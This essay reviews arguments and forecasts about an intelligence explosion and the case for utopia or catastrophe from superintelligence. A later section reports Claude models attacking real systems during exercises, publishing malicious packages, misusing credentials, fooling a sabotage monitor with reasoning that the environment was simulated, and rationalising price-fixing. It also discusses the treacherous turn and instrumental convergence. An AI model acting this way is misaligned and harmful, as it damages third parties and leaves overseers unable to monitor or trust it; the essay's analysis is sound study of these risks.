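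Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The doubling matters more than the 2.3, since only continued improvement would ease the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe. If the doubling continued for another year, models would need a sixteenth of the compute they need now. But the sample is only eight problems, all small enough to serve as a test. Skill at choosing among small experiments may not carry over to decisions about a large training run, where a company can afford only a few attempts and some effects appear only at full scale.

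### Whether the loop is strong enough

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that AI's help falls far short of what an intelligence explosion needs. He accepts that AI is already improving itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, and that better AI may be needed merely to keep progress from slowing.

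Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's assessment has since weakened that part of his case, at least for Anthropic, though the public scores he could see were easier to read as a single jump. The rest of his case does not depend on it. Rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues also put the loop below the threshold, but by less than a factor of two. A year or two of better models could close a gap that small, whereas closing the one Naam estimated would take something closer to a breakthrough. Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

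In *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) stress that each gain costs more than the last. A company can keep its progress steady, or even speed it up, by spending more, and from outside this may look like self-improvement. In a self-sustaining loop, the improved models would have to supply the extra research themselves. If doubling a model's capability takes three times as much research as the previous doubling, but the better model supplies only twice as much, progress slows as soon as the company stops adding money.

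The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) took the opposite view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. A major reason for the change of mind was how quickly AI went from providing useful assistance in mathematics to settling famous open problems. Patel expects something similar to happen in AI research. OpenAI drew the same comparison in the post on its loss record and considered an avalanche of pretraining advances conceivable as early as 2027.

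Mathematics is good evidence that a field can seem to resist automation until shortly before it is automated. It also counts against the idea that research requires an insight that only people have. But mathematicians need no laboratory and can check a proof cheaply. In AI research, a new training method may look promising in small tests and fail in a large one, and finding out takes weeks and a great deal of money. Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics, such as making training code faster, and models have improved most in those parts. *TasteVal* is the best sign so far that the improvement extends to work that is harder to check, and Patel's analogy becomes more convincing the more widely that result holds.

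### Telling a one-off speed-up from a loop

If one change caused Anthropic's acceleration, such as a new training method or a first generation of useful agents, its index should keep rising at a constant rate along the new, steeper slope. If the loop sustains itself, the slope should keep increasing, even without more staff or computing power.

These paths stay close together for some time. Suppose the index either continues at 29 points a year or starts at that pace and doubles it every year. The accelerating path is ahead by less than 1 point after three months, about 3 after six months, and 13 after a year. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is nearly 7 points wide. Anthropic may be able to compare its own models more precisely, but half a year of scores would still do little to distinguish the two paths.

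Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the data and tested how well each predicted the rest. By April 2026, three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Curve fitting alone can't identify the cause, which appeared to be a change of method, the introduction of reasoning models.

To identify why models are improving faster, researchers also need to know how much staff and computing power went into the work. Leading companies are unlikely to hold both constant for a year to see whether the acceleration continues, so researchers would have to measure these inputs and subtract their effect. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their computing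 power. Comparable figures from several companies would help researchers distinguish a feedback loop from the effect of a change in method that the companies made at different times. These figures would not be enough by themselves, because AI could perform 90% of the tasks in a project and still leave the slowest ones to people.

Each cycle of the loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. For a new model this can be many months, so a year of accelerated progress at Anthropic covers only a few cycles, and the models that Anthropic's most capable systems helped to design may not have appeared yet.

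## How the predicted dates have held up

The laboratory data on self-improvement cover about a year. People have been predicting the date of human-level AI for more than sixty years, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

### The early dates

| Author | Made in | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research | 1965 | Within twenty years, machines can do any work a person can do | Failed |
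| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more probable than not within the twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

Simon gave no odds and was plainly wrong. If Kurzweil's figures are roughly right, the hardware alone ruled out Simon's date. By his formula, $1,000 bought about a million calculations per second in 1985, so a billion dollars would have bought only a ten-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for one brain. Good's prediction is harder to fault, because someone who calls an event "more probable than not" expects to be wrong fairly often. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and so far neither has happened.

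These predictions are famous partly because they were bold, and they make the field look more optimistic than it was. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. The largest group thought it would take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

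In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third of them put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Müller and Bostrom describe the same pattern, with forecasts clustering around "in 25 years or so" regardless of when the question is asked. Bostrom called two decades a sweet spot for such forecasts because it is near enough to seem relevant but leaves time for unknown breakthroughs. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, but this result came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that they had misread a column as marking experts when it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and they agreed with her. The error did not affect their finding about the 15-to-25-year cluster.

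Unlike forecasters who have pushed their dates back, Kurzweil has kept to 2029 for more than twenty years.

### Kurzweil's scorecards

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later graded the 2009 list and counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, or 127 of 147 by another count. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* describes an attempt to check his grading. Armstrong split the 2009 list into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, though only one rated every statement. A separate group did the same through Youtopia, a volunteering website. In 2020, another 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019, and 24 of them completed the whole list.

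| Who graded | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% or 94% | 14% or 6% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24% | About 65% |

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because the score depends on where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave him credit for an obvious prediction. Splitting can also lower his score, because if three statements all depend on a fourth that fails, the volunteers count four errors where Kurzweil might count one. Many statements were also vague, and the volunteers could not decide on about a tenth of them.

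The volunteers rated only Kurzweil's predictions, so his scores can't be compared with another forecaster's. Even so, Armstrong thought 30% was well above chance for predictions this specific, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, but the 2019 ones did clearly worse, with about half rated plainly false.

A commenter on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition, machine translation and the wide use of neural networks all arrived, some only just in time for 2019, but carbon nanotube computer chips did not. He did worst on virtual reality. All 34 volunteers agreed on only five statements, and all five were false predictions about it, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and convincing artificial touch. His best-rated predictions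 included one that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about their privacy.

He also tended to confuse what people could do with what they would want to do. He expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. The technology existed, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic of 2020, when most meetings and teaching briefly moved online.

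His overall score is a poor guide to the date of human-level AI, which is mostly a matter of software, where his record is best. Doubling all his timelines to correct for his optimism would move a prediction made in 1999 for 2029 to 2059, but that may be too large a correction for AI.

### The surveys behind Bostrom's dates

Bostrom did not trust Kurzweil's curve and relied on surveys of experts, mainly one he ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person, the standard Bostrom also used in *Superintelligence*. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability, assuming no major disruption to science. They also estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival and within thirty.

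They invited 549 people from four groups and 170 replied, a response rate of 31%. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human level by | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
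| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Across all respondents, the median year for a 10% chance of human-level AI was 2022, and for a 90% chance it was 2075. The average year for a 50% chance was 2081, much later than the median, because a few people chose dates centuries away. Twenty-eight people answered "never" when asked for the 90% year. These experts gave little support to a fast takeoff. Most thought superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI, but over decades.

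*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on later, much larger surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace and colleagues used a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom, asking when unaided machines could do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked some respondents when machines could do the same for every occupation.

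| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The dates in the two columns should be nearly the same, since a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks. In 2023 they were 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The people asked about occupations had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and two other jobs before answering, which may have brought particular obstacles to mind.

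Another change of wording had a smaller effect but still doubled the predicted wait. When respondents to the 2023 survey were given a probability and asked for a year, the 50% date for all tasks was 17 years away. When they were given a year and asked for a probability, it was 34 years away. The published dates combine both versions, and they also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then pool the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* With the same respondents, a survey date such as 2047 could therefore easily have been a decade or more earlier or later.

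The wording stayed much the same between surveys, so their dates can be compared. The predicted date for all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But the 2022 and 2023 surveys also shared 32 questions about specific tasks, and those dates moved earlier by only one year on average. If researchers had worked out the date for all tasks from the dates for specific tasks, I would expect the specific dates to have moved more. The date for all tasks therefore probably reflects a general impression of how fast AI is progressing.

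Forecasts of what would follow human-level AI changed less. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of human-level AI, the same as in 2016, and a 60% chance within thirty years, up from 50%. The median respondent also saw about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

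### Who answers a survey about AGI

Fisher and Severini argue that Bostrom's surveys brought back the singularity thinking he wanted to avoid. People who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized. They think the survey hides the influence of Vinge and Kurzweil and gives the two writers' expectations "an air of scientific credibility".

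Who chose to answer may have skewed the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to do so. Only three did, too few to show whether the people who didn't reply held different views.

A better test is to compare the four groups. The AGI enthusiasts gave 2040 for human-level AI, and the most-cited authors, most of whom had probably never heard of the organizers, gave 2050. The philosophy conference, where Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker, gave 2048. Leaving out the enthusiasts would therefore move the date by about ten years, and Bostrom's "by mid-century" would still hold. The groups differ much more on superintelligence. The enthusiasts gave a 90% chance that it would arrive within thirty years of human-level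 AI, and the most-cited authors gave 50%. The objection is therefore stronger against the forecast of superintelligence than against the date of human-level AI.

The later surveys weaken the objection further because they invited people based on their publications, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Fisher and Severini could answer that singularity thinking had spread through AI research as a whole. It had not by 2006, when 82% of the voters at the anniversary conference said "more than fifty years" or "never", though that question was demanding.

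None of this shows that AI researchers are good at predicting AI. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast, known as "biological anchors", that put the arrival of AGI in the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AGI by averaging several guesses based on biology, such as the computing done by a human brain or by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra then projected how fast developers' effective compute would grow toward that amount.

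Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the model has held up well. AI improved mainly through more computing, and Cotra's forecast of how fast companies would raise their spending was close. The big error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra started from a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to about 30%, expecting a general system to be harder to improve. The actual gain at the frontier was about 200% a year.

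Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. It had to grow around a trillionfold, which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least attention. Kurzweil was too optimistic about the price of computing, but companies made up for this by spending more, so if his prediction of 2029 turns out to be right, it will be partly because his errors cancelled out.

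Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. Experts who joined a forecasting panel in 2025 were more optimistic but disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

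Shorter-term forecasts often erred in the same direction. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress over the coming year. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Todd later predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and by September AI had reached 94%.

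Something similar happened with a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Respondents predicted the longest software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. Experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) all gave median answers between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

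Todd concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred, except the heads of AI companies, who expected slightly faster progress. His assessment covers only 18 months, and progress sped up during that time. Forecasters also overestimated some results. The AI Digest respondents expected AI to solve 88% of a well-known set of programming problems by the end of 2025, and it solved 81%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

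Predicting the next year of AI progress accurately may not help much in predicting when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the questions for 2025. They largely agreed about what AI would soon score on tests but disagreed about how much a high score changes in the real world, which one year of test results cannot settle.

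### Writing the future year by year

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, tried another method in his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote down his best guess for the following year, treated it as having happened, guessed the year after that, and continued this way to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

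His predictions about the technology were very accurate. More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted a wave of excitement about chatbots in 2023, with training runs that cost over $100 million and paid for themselves. He expected that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also expected no AI-driven growth in GDP by then. He correctly predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China but dated them to 2024, two years late.

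Kokotajlo's worst misses were about society. He predicted that a flood of AI propaganda and censorship would split Americans into political camps with separate versions of the internet. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He admits to some luck with the exact years. An interview is a looser test than a list of 172 statements, but few people in 2021 wrote anything about 2026 that has held up as well.

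Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the same method for a better-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which an American company fully automates its programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because the many later years, each unlikely, together add up to a good deal of probability.

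AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while programming scores and AI's contribution to research were behind. The top American company's lead was at most two months, instead of the predicted three to nine. At 65% of the pace, the passage from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, the project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

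That grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead. Like Kurzweil, they were grading themselves, but their results were much less flattering. An outside estimate was close to theirs. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the consultant Johannes Haus, who tracks 66 testable claims from the scenario, had put progress at about 70% of the projected pace until METR published its findings on Anthropic.

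Their own dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, METR's assessment led to the biggest change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other.

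The new date is less certain than the agreement among them suggests. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance. They updated the model by discarding every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate, and the small, unusual set that remained gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All of these methods rely on either METR's figures, which outsiders can only partly check, or Anthropic's own reports.

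### The range in late 2026

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, a figure he described as provisional. Two days later, in a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

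Part of the gap between the forecasts comes from their different milestones. A system could qualify as a minimal AGI years before machines can do every job, and respondents to the 2023 survey gave widely different dates even for two descriptions of nearly the same event. The rest comes from disagreement about how quickly strong test results will lead to automated work. Erdil has long expected this to take a good while, yet his date is seven years earlier than the one AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines that could do every task.

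## Why the outcome was expected to be utopia or catastrophe

Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that could carry out almost any project that physics allows. How it used this power would depend on its goals, or on those of whoever controlled it. It could end disease and poverty if those goals suited people, but nobody could stop it if they did not. Kurzweil expected a very good future for a different reason: people would gain this power themselves by merging with the machines.

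### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil expected people to defeat aging in stages. Good habits and present-day medicine would keep many adults alive until biotechnology could slow aging, and biotechnology would keep them alive until robots the size of blood cells could repair the body from inside. He thought people who looked after their health might reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy every year.

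The same robots would link the brain to computers. Kurzweil thought the result would still be the same person, because the change would be gradual and the body already replaces much of its material over time. Later, people and their machines would turn nearby matter into computers and spread outward from Earth.

Kurzweil assumed that no single owner would control the technology. He argued that new technology starts out expensive and unreliable and then becomes cheap and good, as mobile phones did, so the rich would have only a short head start. He also saw dangers in advanced AI, and in *The Singularity Is Near* he conceded that no purely technical safeguard would hold back a greater intelligence. He relied instead on open markets and gradual development to make AI reflect the values of the society that built it.

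Merging humans with AI would leave much of the question of control open. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will grow a billionfold by 2045, in which case almost all the thinking in a merged mind would be artificial. Whether life went well for the person would depend on the goals of the artificial part, which is the problem Bostrom started from.

### Bostrom's solved world

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could probably, among other things, end aging and disease, make computer copies of human minds, and revive people frozen after death. He thought all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits. If the total were vast enough, the exact division would matter little, since even a tiny share would be enough for a very long and very good life.

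He said this future could be lost if the makers built the machine to serve only themselves or made a mistake in specifying its goals. Some mistakes could be hard to spot, producing a "false utopia" that looks desirable in advance but has irreversibly lost something people need to flourish.

Two decades later, in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumed that people had developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and made good use of the wealth it created. In this world, machines do all the work and no practical purpose requires human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". People can also change human nature at will. The loss extends well beyond jobs, because people have little reason to exercise if a pill gives the same fitness, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge straight into the brain.

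The remaining problem is what gives such a life a purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* describes this as a move from the existential threat of Bostrom's earlier book to an "existentialist" one. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom considers sources of purpose such as honoring traditions or making the universe more interesting. A friend could also give someone a purpose by asking for something only that person can do, since handing the task to a machine would not fulfill the request. The magazine objects that Bostrom never asks how anything other than humans would fare in a solved world. It calls the idea of unchanged humans ruling such a world a fantasy, because anyone who lived to see it would change. Kurzweil's future avoids this objection because it involves deliberately changing people.

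Kurzweil predicted that power would spread widely, while Bostrom assumed good governance so that he could study what would come after it. He had explained in *Superintelligence* why he doubted that things would go so well.

### The argument for catastrophe

The case in *Superintelligence* has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Its final goals need not resemble human ones.
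3. Almost any final goal gives it reason to acquire resources and to resist interference.
4. Human bodies consist of useful matter, and people depend on land, energy and other things that the machine could use.
5. So existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, unless the makers set its goals well beforehand.

Bostrom used "existential catastrophe" to mean either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term would therefore include a world in which people survived but a machine kept nearly everything.

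The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended it by using "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be very good at achieving its goals.

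The third premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom discussed five such means and gave exceptions to each:

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When an agent might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working toward its goal | An exact copy could do the work |
| Keeping the same goals | A later self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones | Changing a goal would make its promises credible |
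| More intelligence | Better decisions | It can get reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | More results from the same inputs | Development costs more than it is worth |
| More resources | More material, energy and computing | Rivals already hold them |

Bostrom's best-known illustration, from the 2003 paper, is a hypothetical superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and, without any hostility toward people, turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

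A modest goal is safe only if it also gives the machine a reason to leave other things alone. Orthogonality allows a machine to aim at very little, and Bostrom gave the example of one built to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly, and each check makes success very slightly more certain. If the machine loses nothing by using these resources and has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

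### The restatement by Yudkowsky and Soares

In Bostrom's paperclip example, somebody gives the machine its goal. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adapted the argument to systems that learn. They emphasize that developers now grow their models instead of writing them by hand, and do not understand how the models work inside. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) summarizes this part of the book.

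Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards behavior without determining what preferences a system will end up with. They compare it to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. A superintelligence might likewise satisfy its preferences in ways that its developers never intended and that leave no room for people.

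According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, such a system would prevent people from damaging its infrastructure, for instance with nuclear weapons, and would stop other projects and its own developer from building a competitor. It would have an incentive to hide its activities until it had finished.

Bostrom called catastrophe a plausible default, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certain. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that being opaque does not make a system strategic. They are right that ignorance of a model's workings cannot by itself justify near-certainty, since it means only that developers can't rule out dangerous goals. To justify near-certainty, one must also show that nearly all the goals that training might produce would be fatal.

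### Possible goals and probable goals

The close race of late 2026 counts against the first premise for now, although people could also lose control to many AI systems at once.

A simpler objection to the orthogonality thesis is that it concerns which goals are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote to his 2012 paper that the thesis covers logical possibility and does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in. But he also wrote that a machine interested only in the digits of pi would be "probably technically easier" to build than one with human values. That made sense if programmers had to write the goal out, since pi is easy to define and human welfare is not. The reverse seems true of today's models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody has an obvious way to train such a model to care only about pi.

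Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, because their argument does not assume that an AI would have a simple goal. A system could pick up most human concerns in a distorted form, or miss an important one. The probability of disaster therefore depends on how much distortion people could survive, and neither book gives a way to measure that.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. A possible reply in Bostrom's 2003 paper is that an agent judges its options, including changing its goal, by the goal it has when it chooses. A machine that aims to make paperclips can foresee that it would make fewer of them if its goal changed. The objection may still show that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals,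 but it is less reassuring about a machine built to bring about a particular future.

Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) rejects the whole picture as anthropomorphic. It argues that programmers put goals into software, but code contains no desire and so does no "seeking". It concedes that Bostrom's machine needs no feelings and that a mindless optimizer could in theory wipe out humanity. Whether AI systems pursue goals in the sense that matters depends on what they do when something gets in their way, and by 2026 there was evidence on that.

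### What Claude did on the open internet

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

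Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When this failed, it found a free email service and registered with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It then published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

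Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the run and strengthened the signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no coordination between them, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal what they had done.

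This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. Money, a phone number and an account are useful for almost any goal, and the model sought them to find one piece of text. The models did not try to do the more alarming things on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources for later or protecting themselves. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't.

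### Values learned from human text

Many people who work on language models think the paperclip scenario is unlikely because a model that learns to predict human text has to learn what people value, including the many unstated conditions on any request. Bostrom anticipated part of this argument in 2014, when he wrote that a machine told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent grins even if it knew that nobody meant that, because its goal would still be smiles.

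The 2026 incidents suggest that models understand human values but do not reliably act on them. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued. In a separate business exercise, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after calling the practice unethical.

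These models made excuses, which a paperclip maximizer would not need to do. This suggests that human norms have some influence on their behavior, but a hard task can be enough to weaken that influence. That is more encouraging than Bostrom's thought experiment, but it is a poor basis for giving such systems much more power.

### Whether people would notice in time

Another hopeful argument is that dangerous systems will fail in small ways first and developers will fix the problems. Bostrom's reply was the "treacherous turn". If a system with bad goals expects people to test it, it has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to ignore them. Safe and dangerous systems would therefore both behave well during testing.

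Good behavior can be some evidence of safety, although this argument, taken strictly, implies that it never is and that today's models might already be waiting for a chance to behave differently. A system would have to start deceiving people before it was good at it, so some of its early attempts would probably be clumsy. Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. After the incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

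Early correction also seems to work to some extent. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic traced part of the problem to its decision to release a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task could not be done. Employees had found this version much more usable than one trained with the exercises. The company now calls removing them a mistake.

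But Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic later ran the incident past a monitor meant to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. So a model can defeat oversight without trying to, by giving excuses that it believes or claims to believe. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. What the model discloses can therefore depend on who it thinks is watching, though this is far from a treacherous turn.

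Quillette argues that a lot has to go "consistently and infallibly wrong" for Bostrom's prediction to come true. In the Mythos 5 case, several protections failed together. The exercise was connected to the internet, the usual safeguards were switched off for the test, and the audits had missed the problem. The damage was limited, and Anthropic says its newer live monitors would reliably have caught the behavior. But the company was assessing its own models, and METR has agreed to investigate independently.

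### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom has since changed the question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old they would have about 1,400. If x is the probability that the machine kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

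(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The threshold depends heavily on how much life the machine adds. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

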